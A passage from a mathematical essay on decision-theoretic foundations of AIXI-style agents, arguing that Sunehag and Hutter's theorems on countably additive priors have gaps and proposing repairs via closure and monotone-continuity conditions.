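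In terms of probabilities, $f$ assigns $2^{-(k+1)}$ to environment $k$. These probabilities add up to one half. The other half is part of the probability that the environment's number is above $n$, however large $n$ is, but no individual environment receives any of it.

The same objects appear in economics as prices. *Fatou's Lemma, Galerkin Approximations and the Existence of Walrasian Equilibria* (2016) considers an economy in which a bundle of goods is a bounded function, so a price system is a finitely additive measure. Following earlier work, it sets aside prices that behave like a Banach limit because they "have no economic interpretation", and looks only for equilibria with countably additive prices. In the betting case, we can at least describe the corresponding belief, which is that the true environment is further down the list than any number we name. Whether a rational agent may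 believe this depends on how its judgement of a bet should relate to its judgements of the bet's truncations.

An agent can satisfy all four axioms and still give every environment weight zero. Sunehag and Hutter offer as an example the agent that accepts $x$ exactly when $L(x) \ge 0$, but this agent breaks their fourth axiom. The bet $(1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots)$ wins in every environment, so the agent must not count it as rejectable, yet $L$ gives 0 to both the bet and its negative, so the agent accepts both. A tie-break fixes this. Let the agent accept $x$ if $L(x) > 0$, or if $L(x) = 0$ and $\sum 2^{-k}x_k \ge 0$. This agent meets all four axioms, and the functional that represents it in Theorem 23 is still $L$, with $p_k = 0$ for every $k$.

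### A gap in the proof

The proof of Theorem 23 follows the finite case: Sunehag and Hutter separate the interiors of the cones $Z$ and $-Z$ with a hyperplane, which gives $f$. (A bet lies in the interior of $Z$ if the agent also accepts all bets within some fixed distance of it.)

In finitely many dimensions this is sound, because the fourth axiom puts bets such as $(1,1,1)$ in the interior of $Z$. In infinitely many dimensions, we have to check that $Z$ has an interior. Mazur's theorem on separating convex sets, as stated in *Banach geometry of arbitrage free markets* (2014), requires one of the two sets to have an interior. An appendix to *The Vanishing Discount problem for Hamilton-Jacobi Equations in the Euclidean Space* (2019) includes a related warning that, at the edge of a closed convex set without an interior, the only functional that supports the set may be the zero functional.

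The theorem holds on $\ell^\infty$ because the constant bet $(1,1,1,\dots)$ is an interior point of $Z$. Any bet at a distance of less than 1 from it has only positive payoffs, so the agent must accept it.

On $c_0$, the fourth axiom does not guarantee that the set of acceptable bets has an interior point. It only obliges the agent to accept bets without losses, and every such bet has bets with losses arbitrarily close to it. Given a bet without losses and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some payoff is smaller than $\varepsilon/2$, because the payoffs tend to zero. Lowering that payoff by $\varepsilon/2$ makes it negative and gives a bet within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original.

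A missing step in a proof does not make a theorem false. For $c_0$, however, there is a counterexample, which readers can check for themselves. It uses a *free ultrafilter*, a way of sorting all sets of environments into "large" and "small" ones that obeys these rules:

- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.
- The environments that two large sets have in common again form a large set.
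- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- No finite set is large.

Any set that leaves out only finitely many environments is therefore large. Which other sets are large depends on the ultrafilter. For example, either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered environments form a large set, but not both.

Now let the agent accept a bet $x$ in $c_0$ whenever the environments with $x_k \ge 0$ form a large set, and let it count $x$ as rejectable whenever it accepts $-x$. The four axioms hold:

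1. Completeness: if the environments with $x_k \ge 0$ do not form a large set, those with $x_k < 0$ do, so $-x$ is acceptable and $x$ is rejectable.
2. Symmetry: this holds by the definition of "rejectable".
3. Sums and multiples: if $x$ and $y$ are acceptable, neither loses on the large set that they have in common, so $\lambda x + \gamma y$ does not lose there either.
4. Sure gains: a bet without losses has $x_k \ge 0$ everywhere, and the set of all environments is large. A bet that loses everywhere has $x_k \ge 0$ nowhere, and the empty set is small.

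Suppose that a functional $f(x) = \sum p_kx_k$ represents this agent. A ticket that pays 1 in environment 5 and nothing elsewhere is acceptable. So is its negative, which loses 1 in environment 5 and nothing elsewhere. Hence $p_5 \ge 0$ and $-p_5 \ge 0$, so $p_5 = 0$. The same holds for every other environment, so $f = 0$.

The zero functional satisfies the two inclusions in Theorem 23, but it does so for any agent, because no bet has $f(x) > 0$ and every bet has $f(x) \ge 0$. Corollary 24 fails, since no probability measure describes this agent. Dropping the requirement that $f$ be continuous doesn't help. For any bet $x$ without losses, let $y$ be the bet with payoffs $\sqrt{x_k}$, which also tend to zero. For every $n$, the bet $y - nx$ has no losses once the payoffs $x_k$ stay below $1/n^2$, so the agent accepts it. Then $f(y) \ge n f(x)$ for every $n$, which is possible only if $f(x)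 = 0$.

The agent accepts every truncated bet, and every bet in $c_0$ is the limit of its truncations. Acceptable bets therefore lie arbitrarily close to every bet, including those the agent refuses, and by symmetry so do rejectable bets. The sets of acceptable and rejectable bets therefore both have empty interiors, which every hyperplane trivially separates.

Such an agent accepts some strange bets. For example, it accepts one that pays $1/k - 1{,}000{,}000/k^2$ in environment $k$. This bet loses 999,999 in environment 1 and keeps losing through environment 999,999. It gains only after environment 1,000,000, and never more than 0.00000025. Yet the agent meets the standard of consistency that the four axioms express, and a bookmaker cannot trap it in a sure loss with finitely many bets, because the sum of those bets would also be acceptable to it and a sure loss is not.

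No program could run this agent, because nobody can write down a free ultrafilter, and mathematicians need the axiom of choice to prove that one exists. The same is true of Banach limits, which the account of $\ell^\infty$ relies on. A similar failure arises without any such axiom in an example that Wortel (2018), in *Lexicographic cones and the ordered projective tensor product*, describes in terms of ordered vector spaces. The environments are numbered by all the integers, including the negative ones, and each bet has only finitely many non-zero payoffs. The agent looks at the non-zero payoff with the lowest number and accepts the bet if that payoff is a gain. It will therefore accept a gain of 1 in environment $-1$ together with a loss of any size in environment 0. Environment $-1$ would need infinitely many times the weight of environment 0, so environment 0 must have weight zero, and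 the same argument applies to every other environment. A program could run this agent, and the example does not contradict Theorem 23 because these bets do not form a Banach space.

In both examples the agent has priorities but no top priority. Gorokhovik (2024) analysed sets of this kind in general in *Infinite-dimensional Convex Cones*. The first three axioms amount to his definition of a "conical halfspace", a convex cone whose complement is also a convex cone. He proved that an ordered family of linear functions, in which some may take precedence over others, describes the bets that such an agent accepts and does not also count as rejectable. For the agent with the tie-break, the family consists of $L$ and the sum, and $L$ takes precedence. If one function takes precedence over all the others, it can serve as the agent's expected value, apart from ties. In the ultrafilter example, every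 function has another ahead of it.

### Repairing the theorem

The simplest repair is to add a fifth axiom, that $Z$ is *closed*, meaning that if the agent accepts bets arbitrarily close to $x$, it also accepts $x$. The ultrafilter agent breaks this axiom because it accepts $(-1, 0, 0, \dots)$, $(-1, -1/2, 0, \dots)$, $(-1, -1/2, -1/3, 0, \dots)$ and so on, but not the bet they converge to, which loses in every environment.

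When $Z$ is closed, the proof no longer depends on interiors. The bet $b = (-1, -1/2, -1/3, \dots)$ is a sure loss, so it lies outside $Z$. A second separation theorem in *Banach geometry of arbitrage free markets* applies to a closed convex set and a disjoint compact convex set, here $Z$ and $\{b\}$. It gives a functional $f$ and a number $c$ with $f(b) < c \le f(z)$ for every acceptable bet $z$. The zero bet is acceptable, so $c \le 0$ and $f(b) < 0$, and therefore $f$ is not the zero functional. If $f(z)$ were negative for some acceptable $z$, then $f$ would be less than $c$ at a large enough multiple of $z$, which is impossible because that multiple is also acceptable. So $f \ge 0$ on all of $Z$. If $f(x) > 0$, then $-x$ cannot be acceptable, so $x$ is acceptable by completeness. On $c_0$, $f(x) = \sum p_kx_k$, where the weights $p_k$ have a finite, positive total, and Corollary 24 follows.

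Requiring $Z$ to be closed also excludes agents like the one in the last section that gave heads a probability of 1/2 but wanted only one side of an even bet. Such preferences between bets of expected value zero are harmless, so one may prefer a weaker axiom. Wortel states a lemma by which $Z$ lies in a closed half-space as long as it is not *dense*, that is, as long as some bet is at a positive distance from all acceptable ones. For a complete agent, this is the same as $Z$ having an interior point. So it is enough that the agent accepts some bet and would still accept it if every payoff changed by less than some fixed amount. For example, an agent with weights $2^{-k}$ accepts a gain of 1 in environment 1, which has an expected value of 1/2, and changing each payoff by less than 1/2 cannot make this negative. The condition is also necessary, because if $f$ is continuous and not zero, every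 bet with $f(x) > 0$ is an interior point of $Z$.

Decision theorists call such conditions *Archimedean*. Roughly, they exclude a gain so important that no multiple of some other gain can match it. A closed $Z$ excludes such gains directly. If the agent accepts $y - nx$ for every $n$, it also accepts $y/n - x$. These bets converge to $-x$, so the agent must accept $-x$ and cannot have strictly wanted $x$. The lecture notes *Generalized Probability Theory* (2025) give the corresponding lemma for general ordered vector spaces. De Cooman (2020), in *Coherent and Archimedean choice in general Banach spaces*, explains that such conditions are meant to make the real numbers sufficient to represent an agent's choices. His theory covers Banach spaces without constant bets, including $c_0$, since the only constant list of payoffs that tends to zero is $(0,0,0,\dots)$.

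The same gap exists in $c_0(w)$ and $\ell^1$, where an arbitrarily small change far down the list can turn any bet without losses into one with a loss. Sunehag and Hutter's proposal to regain countable additivity by moving from $\ell^\infty$ to the larger space $c_0(w)$ therefore also needs the extra axiom. On $\ell^\infty$ no extra axiom is necessary, but if closure is added, $Z$ consists of exactly the bets with $f(x) \ge 0$. The fourth axiom then requires $f$ to be strictly positive at $(1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots)$, so at least one environment must have positive weight. This excludes the agent that follows $L$ with a tie-break, but not the mixture of $L$ with a sum.

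Sunehag and Hutter repeated the theorem in 2015 with the same argument about interiors, which they had already applied directly to $c_0$ in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. A search of the preprint server arXiv turns up no correction. The repair is easy and most designers would accept it, but it changes what the theorem establishes on $c_0$. Sunehag and Hutter present probabilities as a consequence of consistency alone, but the ultrafilter agent is consistent and lacks continuity, which von Neumann and Morgenstern listed as a separate axiom.

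## When do the probabilities add up over an infinite list, and should they?

An agent whose preferences over bounded bets meet the four axioms values a bet $x$ at $f(x) = \sum_k p_kx_k + g(x)$, where $g$ depends only on the payoffs far down the list. We can scale $f$ so that a bet paying 1 in every environment is worth 1. The weights $p_k$ then add up to $1-m$, where $m = g(1,1,1,\dots)$ is the share of the agent's belief that is not assigned to any single environment. If $m = 0$, the probability is countably additive and $g$ vanishes. If $m = 1$, the probability is *purely finitely additive*, and every single environment has probability zero. *The extent of non-conglomerability of finitely additive probabilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1984) starts from the fact that every finitely additive probability splits uniquely into a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive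 part.

A designer who wants to describe an agent by its prior weights needs $m$ to be zero. If $m = 1$, AIXI's formula can't rank policies. If $m$ is between 0 and 1, the formula can rank them, but the agent may rank them differently because it also cares about $g$. The axioms on bounded bets allow all these cases, so the designer needs another reason to rule out a positive $m$.

### De Finetti's lottery

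De Finetti saw no reason to require probabilities to add up over an infinite list. His example was a lottery with one ticket for each whole number, in which every ticket is equally likely to win. If each ticket had positive probability $p$, any set of more than $1/p$ tickets would have a probability above 1, so each ticket must have probability zero. Under countable additivity, the probability that some ticket wins would then also be zero, although one is certain to win. Countable additivity therefore rules out the lottery, but finite additivity allows it, and a Banach limit supplies suitable probabilities.

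*Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) sets out de Finetti's case against requiring countable additivity. We may spread probability evenly over a finite set or an interval of the real line, so it would be odd if we could not do so over the whole numbers. Countable additivity requires a heavy bias, because some finite set of numbers must hold nearly all the probability. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven numbers have more than 99 per cent of it. De Finetti accepted that someone might hold such an opinion, but he objected to a formal axiom forcing it on everyone "instead of being neutral with respect to the evaluations".

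A designer who numbers the computable environments and sees no reason to favour any of them can't give them equal positive weights, because the total would exceed one. If she gives each environment weight zero, she faces the same problem as in de Finetti's lottery, where each ticket has probability zero but some ticket is certain to win.

Howson denies that fairness should count for anything here. He points out that however large a number you name, you must be certain that the winning number is larger. He compares this to the argument that every whole number is small, because 1 is small and adding 1 to a small number gives another small number. The philosophers Wenmackers and Horsten, by contrast, think fairness is central to the idea of a lottery. They give each ticket the same infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. This avoids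 giving tickets probability zero, but Howson cites Alexander Pruss's objection that the lottery's most paradoxical consequence, described below, returns with only an infinitesimal difference.

### A sure loss from infinitely many bets

De Finetti held that a consistent agent should not accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but his own lottery seems to fail this test. An agent that gives each ticket probability zero will sell, for any positive price, a promise to pay 1 if ticket $i$ wins. A bookmaker buys such a promise for every ticket, paying $2^{-(i+1)}$ for the $i$-th (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on), so the agent collects 1/2 in all. One ticket wins, so the agent pays out 1 and loses 1/2 whichever ticket it is.

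An agent with only part of its belief unattached has the same problem. The mixed agent from the discussion of Banach limits gives environment $k$ the probability $2^{-(k+1)}$, and these probabilities add up to 1/2. It will sell a promise on environment $k$ for slightly more than it thinks the promise is worth, say $2^{-(k+1)} + 2^{-(k+2)}$. It collects 3/4 in total and pays out 1. In general, the bookmaker can win any amount below $m$, the unattached probability.

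The four axioms don't exclude this, because they deal with finite sums. In the lottery example, the first $n$ sales add up to a bet that pays

$$-\tfrac12 - 2^{-(n+1)} \text{ if the winning number is at most } n, \qquad \tfrac12 - 2^{-(n+1)} \text{ if it is larger.}$$

The agent is certain that the winning number is larger than $n$, so it values this package at $1/2 - 2^{-(n+1)}$ and accepts it. Only the infinite package pays $-1/2$ in every case, and the agent rejects that package as a single bet. Requiring the set of acceptable bets to be closed does not rule out these preferences either, because the finite packages converge to the sure loss in each environment but not in norm. For every number above $n$, the package of $n$ sales differs from the sure loss by $1 - 2^{-(n+1)}$, which grows from 3/4 towards 1 as $n$ increases.

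De Finetti replied that only finitely many bets should count. Every argument of this kind assumes that a sum of fair bets is itself fair, which he called "the hypothesis of rigidity with respect to risk". He knew this is strictly false for money, since people dislike risk. He accepted it as an approximation because deriving the ordinary rules of probability requires combining at most three bets, and the stakes can be small. Deriving countable additivity requires combining infinitely many bets, and he thought that assuming rigidity in that case amounted to assuming the conclusion. So he called a set of probabilities coherent if no finite part of it leads to a sure loss.

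When an agent's payoffs are already in units of reward, risk aversion is no longer relevant, and the remaining question is whether an agent that accepts each bet on an infinite list must also accept their total. One reason to require this for finite lists was that otherwise the agent's choice depends on how the options are presented. That reason seems to apply here too, since the agent takes every sale on the list but refuses a single bet with the same total payoffs. However, the agent never reaches a stage at which its holdings look bad by its own standards, and no real bookmaker finishes an infinite series of transactions one by one. Howson thinks the infinite argument is perhaps hardly more questionable than the finite one. He also notes that, given the other axioms, countable additivity is necessary and sufficient to avoid these sure losses, provided that only a finite sum changes hands.

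*Countable additivity and the de finetti lottery* (2004) tries to reconcile the two positions with a slightly more general account of betting, under which an agent may give up countable additivity for the lottery. Another approach judges forecasts by their accuracy instead of using bets. De Finetti came to prefer a test under which a set of forecasts is incoherent if some rival set would have a smaller squared error whatever happened. According to Howson, the well-known accuracy arguments don't yield countable additivity without further assumptions either.

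### Knowing in advance what one will believe

The probabilist Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example that does not depend on adding up infinitely many payoffs. A screen is about to show a whole number. Under hypothesis A, the number comes from de Finetti's lottery. Under hypothesis B, it is $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$. You give each hypothesis probability 1/2.

If the screen shows 5, Bayes' rule says you should become certain of hypothesis B, because hypothesis A gave this number probability zero and B gave it 1/32. The same happens with every other number, so you know before you look that you will become certain of B, even though you still consider A and B equally likely.

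This can cost you money in only two trades. Before the screen lights up, you are willing to pay 0.40 for a ticket worth 1 if A is true. Whatever number appears, you will then be certain that the ticket is worthless and sell it for 0.01, for a sure loss of 0.39. As with other arguments about updating, the bookmaker must know in advance how you will revise your beliefs. De Finetti could also object that the second trade stands for infinitely many conditional bets, one for each number, but only one of them takes effect, so the restriction to finitely many bets looks less natural here than it did for the lottery.

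It also makes information harmful. Suppose a bet wins 2 if A is true and loses 1 if B is true. Its expected value is now 1/2, so you want it, but you will refuse it once you have seen the number on the screen. By your present estimate, looking before you decide lowers your expected winnings by 1/2, so you should be willing to pay up to that amount to avoid looking. For an agent that is meant to learn from what it observes, this is a more serious defect than being exploitable by a bookmaker who needs infinitely many bets.

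This failure is called *non-conglomerability*. A *partition* is a set of exclusive possibilities that cover all cases, here the numbers that the screen might show. A probability is *conglomerable* in a partition if every event's unconditional probability lies within any interval that contains all of its conditional probabilities given each possibility. In Dubins's example, the conditional probability of A is 0 given every number, but its unconditional probability is 1/2.

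Countably additive probabilities are conglomerable in every countable partition. Schervish and colleagues showed that, under fairly general conditions, every probability that is only finitely additive fails to be conglomerable in at least one countable partition. They also proved that the failure can be no larger than the share of the purely finitely additive part. In Dubins's example this share is 1/2, and the gap between the two probabilities of A is also 1/2, so the failure is as large as the bound allows. In *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, Dubins (1975) studied a related property, whether a probability can be recovered by averaging its conditional probabilities over a partition. For some partitions, he found probabilities that cannot be closely approximated by any probability with this property.

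De Finetti conceded that the example looks paradoxical, but said that such surprises are "called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He also proposed a family of betting rules, one for each number $i$. The rule is to bet on B if the screen shows at most $i$ and on A if it shows more. If A is true the rule is right with probability 1, and if B is true it is right with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. Overall it is right with probability $1 - 2^{-(i+1)}$, which is more than 99 per cent when $i = 6$. A larger $i$ is always better, so none of these rules is best. An agent that follows Bayes' rule bets on B every time and expects to be right half the time. De Finetti's calculation is correct, but it means that an agent with these beliefs expects to do better if it does not update them by Bayes' rule.

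In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, Howson (2014) accepted this conclusion. He defended de Finetti's rejection of countable additivity and gave up conditionalisation, the rule that your new probabilities should equal your old conditional ones. He argued from a *reflection principle*, that if you know a sound method will lead you to some probability, you should adopt that probability now. In Dubins's example, you know that conditionalisation will make you certain of B. If it were a sound method here, you should already be certain of B. That demand is absurd, so conditionalisation can't be a sound method in this case.

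In the later paper, Howson called this a "strategy of despair", because Bayesian agents learn from experience by conditionalisation. He now attributed the problem to the lottery. If Sunehag and Hutter's agents are to keep updating by conditionalisation, they also need a way to avoid beliefs like those in the example.

### A weaker rule, and how far it goes

As a remedy, Howson proposed a rule he called C-minus, which is weaker than countable additivity. Under this rule, if each of countably many propositions has probability 1, then so does the proposition that they are all true. The lottery breaks the rule because each ticket has probability 1 of not winning, but the probability that no ticket wins is zero.

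Howson defended the rule with an analogy to logic. In ordinary first-order logic, anything that follows from infinitely many premises already follows from finitely many of them, so if all the premises have probability 1, finite additivity is enough to give the conclusion probability 1. But probability theory often uses infinitely long "and" and "or" statements. With these, a conclusion may need infinitely many premises, and finite additivity no longer guarantees that it has probability 1. Howson thought it arbitrary for certainty to carry over from premises to conclusions in the first case but not in the second.

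C-minus also excludes Dubins's beliefs. For each number $n$, the statement "if the screen shows $n$, then A is false" has probability 1. If all these statements are true, A is false, because the screen must show some number. So under C-minus, A must have probability zero from the start.

For a countable class of environments, C-minus doesn't guarantee the designer weights that sum to 1. It guarantees only that at least one environment has positive weight, because otherwise the lottery argument would apply. The mixed agent, with weights $2^{-(k+1)}$ and half of its belief unattached, gives every environment positive weight, so only the impossible event has probability zero. Any statement about the environment's number that has probability 1 must then be true in every environment, and so must any combination of such statements. The agent therefore satisfies C-minus, at least for events that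 concern only which environment it is in, although $m$ is still 1/2. Howson left the question of full countable additivity open.

The usual objection to arguments from conglomerability is that they rule out too much. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a line one metre long. Each exact point has probability zero, and there are too many points to list. *NONCONGLOMERABILITY FOR COUNTABLY ADDITIVE MEASURES THAT ARE NOT κ-ADDITIVE* (2016) considers probabilities that are countably additive but fail to add up over some larger infinite collection. It shows that, under certain structural assumptions, these probabilities also fail to be conglomerable, in partitions with uncountably many members. Anyone who demands conglomerability in every partition would then have to give up the even distribution for the dart, along with most of applied statistics.

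Howson defends requiring additivity only for countable partitions, because a measurement identifies a small interval rather than an exact point, and a line can be divided into at most countably many intervals of positive length. The question of uncountable partitions doesn't arise if the agent bets only on which member of a countable class is the true environment, since every partition of a countable set is countable. It does arise if the agent also bets on complete infinite histories, because there may be uncountably many of them.

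The other common argument for countable additivity is that it is useful. Many central theorems of probability rely on it, including the strong law of large numbers, and so do the results showing that agents with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates. Howson warns against using these results about agreement as evidence for the axiom, because they are part of what a critic disputes. De Finetti thought that finitely additive probability could support strong enough versions of such theorems. Andrei Kolmogorov, who introduced the axiom in 1933, claimed only that researchers had found it expedient.

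### Adding continuity to the preferences

Savage's axioms and other theories based on utility do not imply countable additivity, so a representation theorem needs an extra axiom to guarantee it. C. Villegas added one in 1964 for judgments of which event is more likely. It applies to events that grow towards a limit, such as "the environment's number is at most $n$" as $n$ increases. If an event B is at least as likely as each of these events, the axiom requires B to be at least as likely as the limit. The lottery violates this axiom because an impossible event is as likely as "the winning number is at most $n$" for every $n$, since all have probability zero, but it is less likely than "some number wins".

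Kenneth Arrow (1970) used a corresponding condition on preferences between acts, called *monotone continuity*, which Sunehag and Hutter mention as the assumption that guarantees countable additivity in Savage's setting. If you strictly prefer $x$ to $y$, then for any outcome $c$ and large enough $n$, you should still prefer $x$ when $c$ replaces its payoffs in all environments after the $n$-th. The same should hold if you change $y$ instead. For example, if you would like a free penny, there must be some $n$ so large that you would still take the penny even if doing so brought a fixed disaster in every environment after the $n$-th.

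One can see why this forces $m$ to be zero. Start with the bet that pays 1 everywhere, which any of our agents strictly prefers to nothing. Now let it pay $c$ after the $n$-th environment. As $n$ grows, its value approaches

$$(1-m) + cm,$$

because the unattached belief always concerns environments further down the list than $n$. If $m$ is positive, this limit is negative for a large enough loss $c$, so the agent rejects the changed bet for all large $n$ and breaks the axiom. For the mixed agent, with $m = 1/2$, any loss greater than 1 is enough.

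### Sunehag and Hutter's monotone agents

Sunehag and Hutter state their own condition in terms of truncations, where $x^j$ is the bet $x$ with all payoffs after the $j$-th environment set to zero. They first prove that if $f(x^j)$ tends to $f(x)$ for every bounded bet $x$, then $f(x)$ is the sum $\sum p_kx_k$. This result follows directly from the earlier one on truncations. But its condition concerns the functional $f$, and an axiom should concern the agent's decisions. So their Definition 26 calls a decision maker *monotone* if for every bounded bet $x$ there is some $N$ such that the agent makes the same decision on $x$ as on every truncation $x^j$ with $j \ge N$.

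The definition excludes an agent that accepts a bet when its Banach limit is at least zero. Every truncation has limit 0, so this agent accepts all truncated bets, including those of $(-1,-1,-1,\dots)$, which it refuses. Theorem 28 then states that for any monotone agent that meets the four axioms on bounded bets, there are weights $p_k \ge 0$ with a finite total such that

$$\Big\{x : \sum_k p_kx_k > 0\Big\} \subseteq Z \subseteq \Big\{x : \sum_k p_kx_k \ge 0\Big\}.$$

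To prove it, Sunehag and Hutter suppose that the agent accepts a bet $x$ for which the sum is negative. The partial sums $p_1x_1 + \dots + p_jx_j$ are then negative for all large $j$. Since $f(x^j)$ equals the partial sum, the agent rejects all long truncations of $x$, which contradicts monotonicity. So the sum is at least zero for every bet the agent accepts. If the sum is positive and the agent refuses $x$, then by completeness and symmetry it accepts $-x$, whose sum is negative, which contradicts the result just proved.

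The proof is sound as far as it goes, but the definition is much too strong. The following check appears in neither of their papers, and readers can verify it by hand. Take the agent with weights $p_j = 2^{-j}$ that accepts a bet when its expected value is at least zero, and offer it

$$x = (-1,\ 3,\ -3,\ 3,\ -3,\ \dots).$$

| Truncation | Expected value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $x^1$ | −1/2 | reject |
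| $x^2$ | −1/2 + 3/4 = 1/4 | accept |
| $x^3$ | 1/4 − 3/8 = −1/8 | reject |
| $x^4$ | −1/8 + 3/16 = 1/16 | accept |

The expected values of the truncations keep halving and changing sign, so the agent's decision on them never settles. The full bet has an expected value of zero. Whatever the agent decides about the full bet, it decides differently on infinitely many truncations, so it isn't monotone, even though its probabilities are countably additive.

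The same problem arises for every prior with infinitely many positive weights. After dropping the environments with weight zero and renumbering the rest, we can choose the payoffs in turn so that the expected value of $x^j$ is $-\varepsilon_j$ for odd $j$ and $+\varepsilon_j$ for even $j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is the smaller of $p_j$ and $p_{j+1}$. To get from one value to the next, the payoff in environment $j$ must have size $(\varepsilon_{j-1} + \varepsilon_j)/p_j$. Both terms in the numerator are at most $p_j$, so no payoff exceeds 2 in size and the bet is bounded. The agent therefore alternates forever between rejecting and accepting the bet's truncations.

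So Definition 26, read literally, admits only agents that give positive weight to finitely many environments. It excludes AIXI with a universal prior, the agent for which Sunehag and Hutter developed the theory. Their claim that the agents with suitably summable weights "are exactly the monotone rational decision makers" is false under their own definition. They repeated the definition and the proof unchanged in 2015.

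Theorem 28 also has a smaller defect, in that its statement allows all the weights to be zero. Like the zero functional earlier, such weights give no information about the agent.

### A condition that works

Bets worth exactly zero cause the difficulty, so the repaired condition excludes them. An agent *strictly* accepts a bet if it accepts the bet and does not also count it as rejectable. Under the repaired condition, an agent that strictly accepts a bounded bet $x$ also strictly accepts all sufficiently long truncations of $x$.

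Together with the four axioms, this implies countable additivity. The linear separation theorem holds unchanged for bounded bets, so the functional $f$ exists and is not zero, and we can again scale it to give the constant bet a value of 1. The agent then strictly accepts any bet $x$ with $f(x) > 0$.

Suppose first that some environment $i$ has positive weight and $m$ is also positive. Consider a bet that pays $1 - a$ in environment $i$ and 1 everywhere else. Its value is $1 - ap_i$, while the values of its truncations approach $1 - m - ap_i$. We can choose $a$ so that the bet's value is positive but this limit is negative. The agent then strictly accepts the bet but rejects all sufficiently long truncations, which violates the condition. For example, the mixed agent, with $p_1 = 1/4$ and $m = 1/2$, values the bet $(-2, 1, 1, 1, \dots)$ at 1/4, but the values of the bet's truncations approach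 $-1/4$.

Now suppose that all the weights are zero. Then $f$ is 0 for every truncated bet, and the agent decides about these bets by a tie-break we know nothing about, so this case needs a different argument. Payoffs in finitely many environments don't affect $f$, so for any $n$ the agent strictly accepts a bet that loses 2 in the first $n$ environments and gains 1 in all later ones. By the condition, it also strictly accepts this bet truncated at some point after the $n$th environment. A gain of 1 throughout the block of environments from there back to the $n$th, excluding the $n$th itself, therefore outweighs a loss of 2 throughout the first $n$. By symmetry, a loss of 1 throughout that block outweighs a gain of 2 throughout the first $n$.

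By using this fact repeatedly, we can divide the whole list into blocks that each outweigh everything before them. The odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks together cover the list, so $f$ gives at least one of these two sets a probability of at least 1/2. Suppose a bet gains 2 throughout that set and loses 1 everywhere else. Its value is at least $2\cdot\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, so the agent strictly accepts it. But if we cut the bet off at the end of any losing block after the first block, the loss of 1 in that block outweighs all earlier gains, none of which is above 2. The agent therefore rejects infinitely many truncations, which breaks the condition. So at least one weight is positive, and by the previous step $m = 0$.

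Conversely, an agent that accepts exactly the bets with $\sum p_kx_k \ge 0$ satisfies the condition for any countably additive prior, because a positive sum has positive partial sums from some point on. An agent with an unusual tie-break could fail, for instance by strictly accepting the alternating bet $(-1, 3, -3, 3, \dots)$, whose value is zero. To allow for such agents, we can apply the condition only to bets that the agent would still accept after some small fixed deduction from every payoff. The proof above uses only bets with positive value, all of which qualify, so the weaker condition still implies countable additivity. Every agent with countably additive probabilities satisfies the weaker condition, however the agent breaks ties.

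The repaired condition is a special case of Arrow's monotone continuity. Truncation is the case $c = 0$, and strictly accepting a bet means preferring it to the bet that always pays 0. Arrow's axiom requires this preference to still hold for large $j$. Sunehag and Hutter's original condition was close to this standard axiom, but it wrongly required decisions to agree even when the agent is indifferent.

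A follower of de Finetti would not accept the repaired condition. To someone who believes in the fair lottery, a bet that pays 1 whichever ticket wins is worth 1, but a bet that pays 1 only if the winning number is at most $j$ is worth nothing, however large $j$ is. The condition forbids this pattern, so he would find it no more persuasive than the infinite series of bets. A designer has a practical reason to adopt it. If an agent satisfies the condition and strictly prefers one bet to another, then there is a finite $j$ such that comparing the bets on only the first $j$ environments, or on any longer initial stretch of the list, gives the same preference. For the mixed agent, there may be no such $j$.

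## How does the result carry over from bets to policies?

In every bet so far, the agent's decision affects what it earns but not which outcome occurs. Betting on a football match, for example, doesn't change the result. A reinforcement learner's actions also affect what it observes, so Sunehag and Hutter extend their theorem to actions, then to whole policies, and finally to policies in a class of environments.

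### When the action changes the odds

Suppose a robot has to take a glass upstairs, using either the stairs or the lift. On the stairs, its reward is 10 if the glass arrives whole and −20 if it breaks, which we write as (10, −20). The lift is slower, and its rewards are (8, −20). If the glass survives the stairs with probability 0.8 and the lift with probability 0.95, the expected rewards are 4 and 6.6, so the robot should take the lift.

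Sunehag and Hutter treat two actions as two separate environments. The agent chooses between action 1, with payoffs $x$, and action 2, with payoffs $y$. According to their Proposition 18, a rational agent has probabilities $p_i$ for the outcomes given action 1 and $q_i$ for the outcomes given action 2, such that it prefers action 1 if $\sum p_ix_i > \sum q_iy_i$ and action 2 if the inequality is reversed.

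The proof relies on a remark that equates this choice with one between action 1 with payoffs $x-y$ and action 2 with no payoffs. We have to read this remark carefully. If we subtract outcome by outcome, the robot's difference is (2, 0). Neither payoff is negative, so the fourth axiom would require the robot to take the stairs, even though the glass breaks more often there. In general, this reading forces $p = q$, so actions never affect the odds.

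The definition before the remark suggests a better reading, because it refers to a bet on a *pair* of events. If outcome $i$ would follow action 1 and outcome $j$ would follow action 2, the difference pays $x_i - y_j$. For the robot, this is 2 if the glass would survive both routes, 30 if it would survive only the stairs, −28 if it would survive only the lift, and 0 if it would break either way. The theorem for finitely many outcomes gives each pair a probability $r_{ij}$, and

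$$\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}(x_i - y_j) = \sum_i p_ix_i - \sum_j q_jy_j,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the marginal probabilities. For the robot the result is $4 - 6.6 = -2.6$, however the glass's fates on the two routes are correlated. Proposition 18 follows. The agent needs no opinion about the correlation, which nobody could observe, because the separation argument also works if we offer only bets of the form $x_i - y_j$.

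This reading also makes a fixed payoff worth the same with either action, since the difference is then zero for every pair. If a robot likes stairs for their own sake, its payoffs must therefore include that liking.

### A whole policy as one choice

An agent that faces $T$ decisions can choose a policy at the start and then follow it. Game theorists call this the *normal form* of a problem. With two actions and two possible percepts, a policy for three steps must specify 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 actions, so there are $2^7 = 128$ policies. For ten steps there are $2^{1023}$. The theorem still applies if we treat each policy as an action and each complete history as an outcome.

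Proposition 21 covers an agent that has already taken some actions and seen some percepts. Its preferences about what to do next correspond to probabilities

$$\Pr(j_t,\dots,j_T \mid a_1,j_1,\dots,a_{t-1},j_{t-1},\,a_t,\dots,a_T)$$

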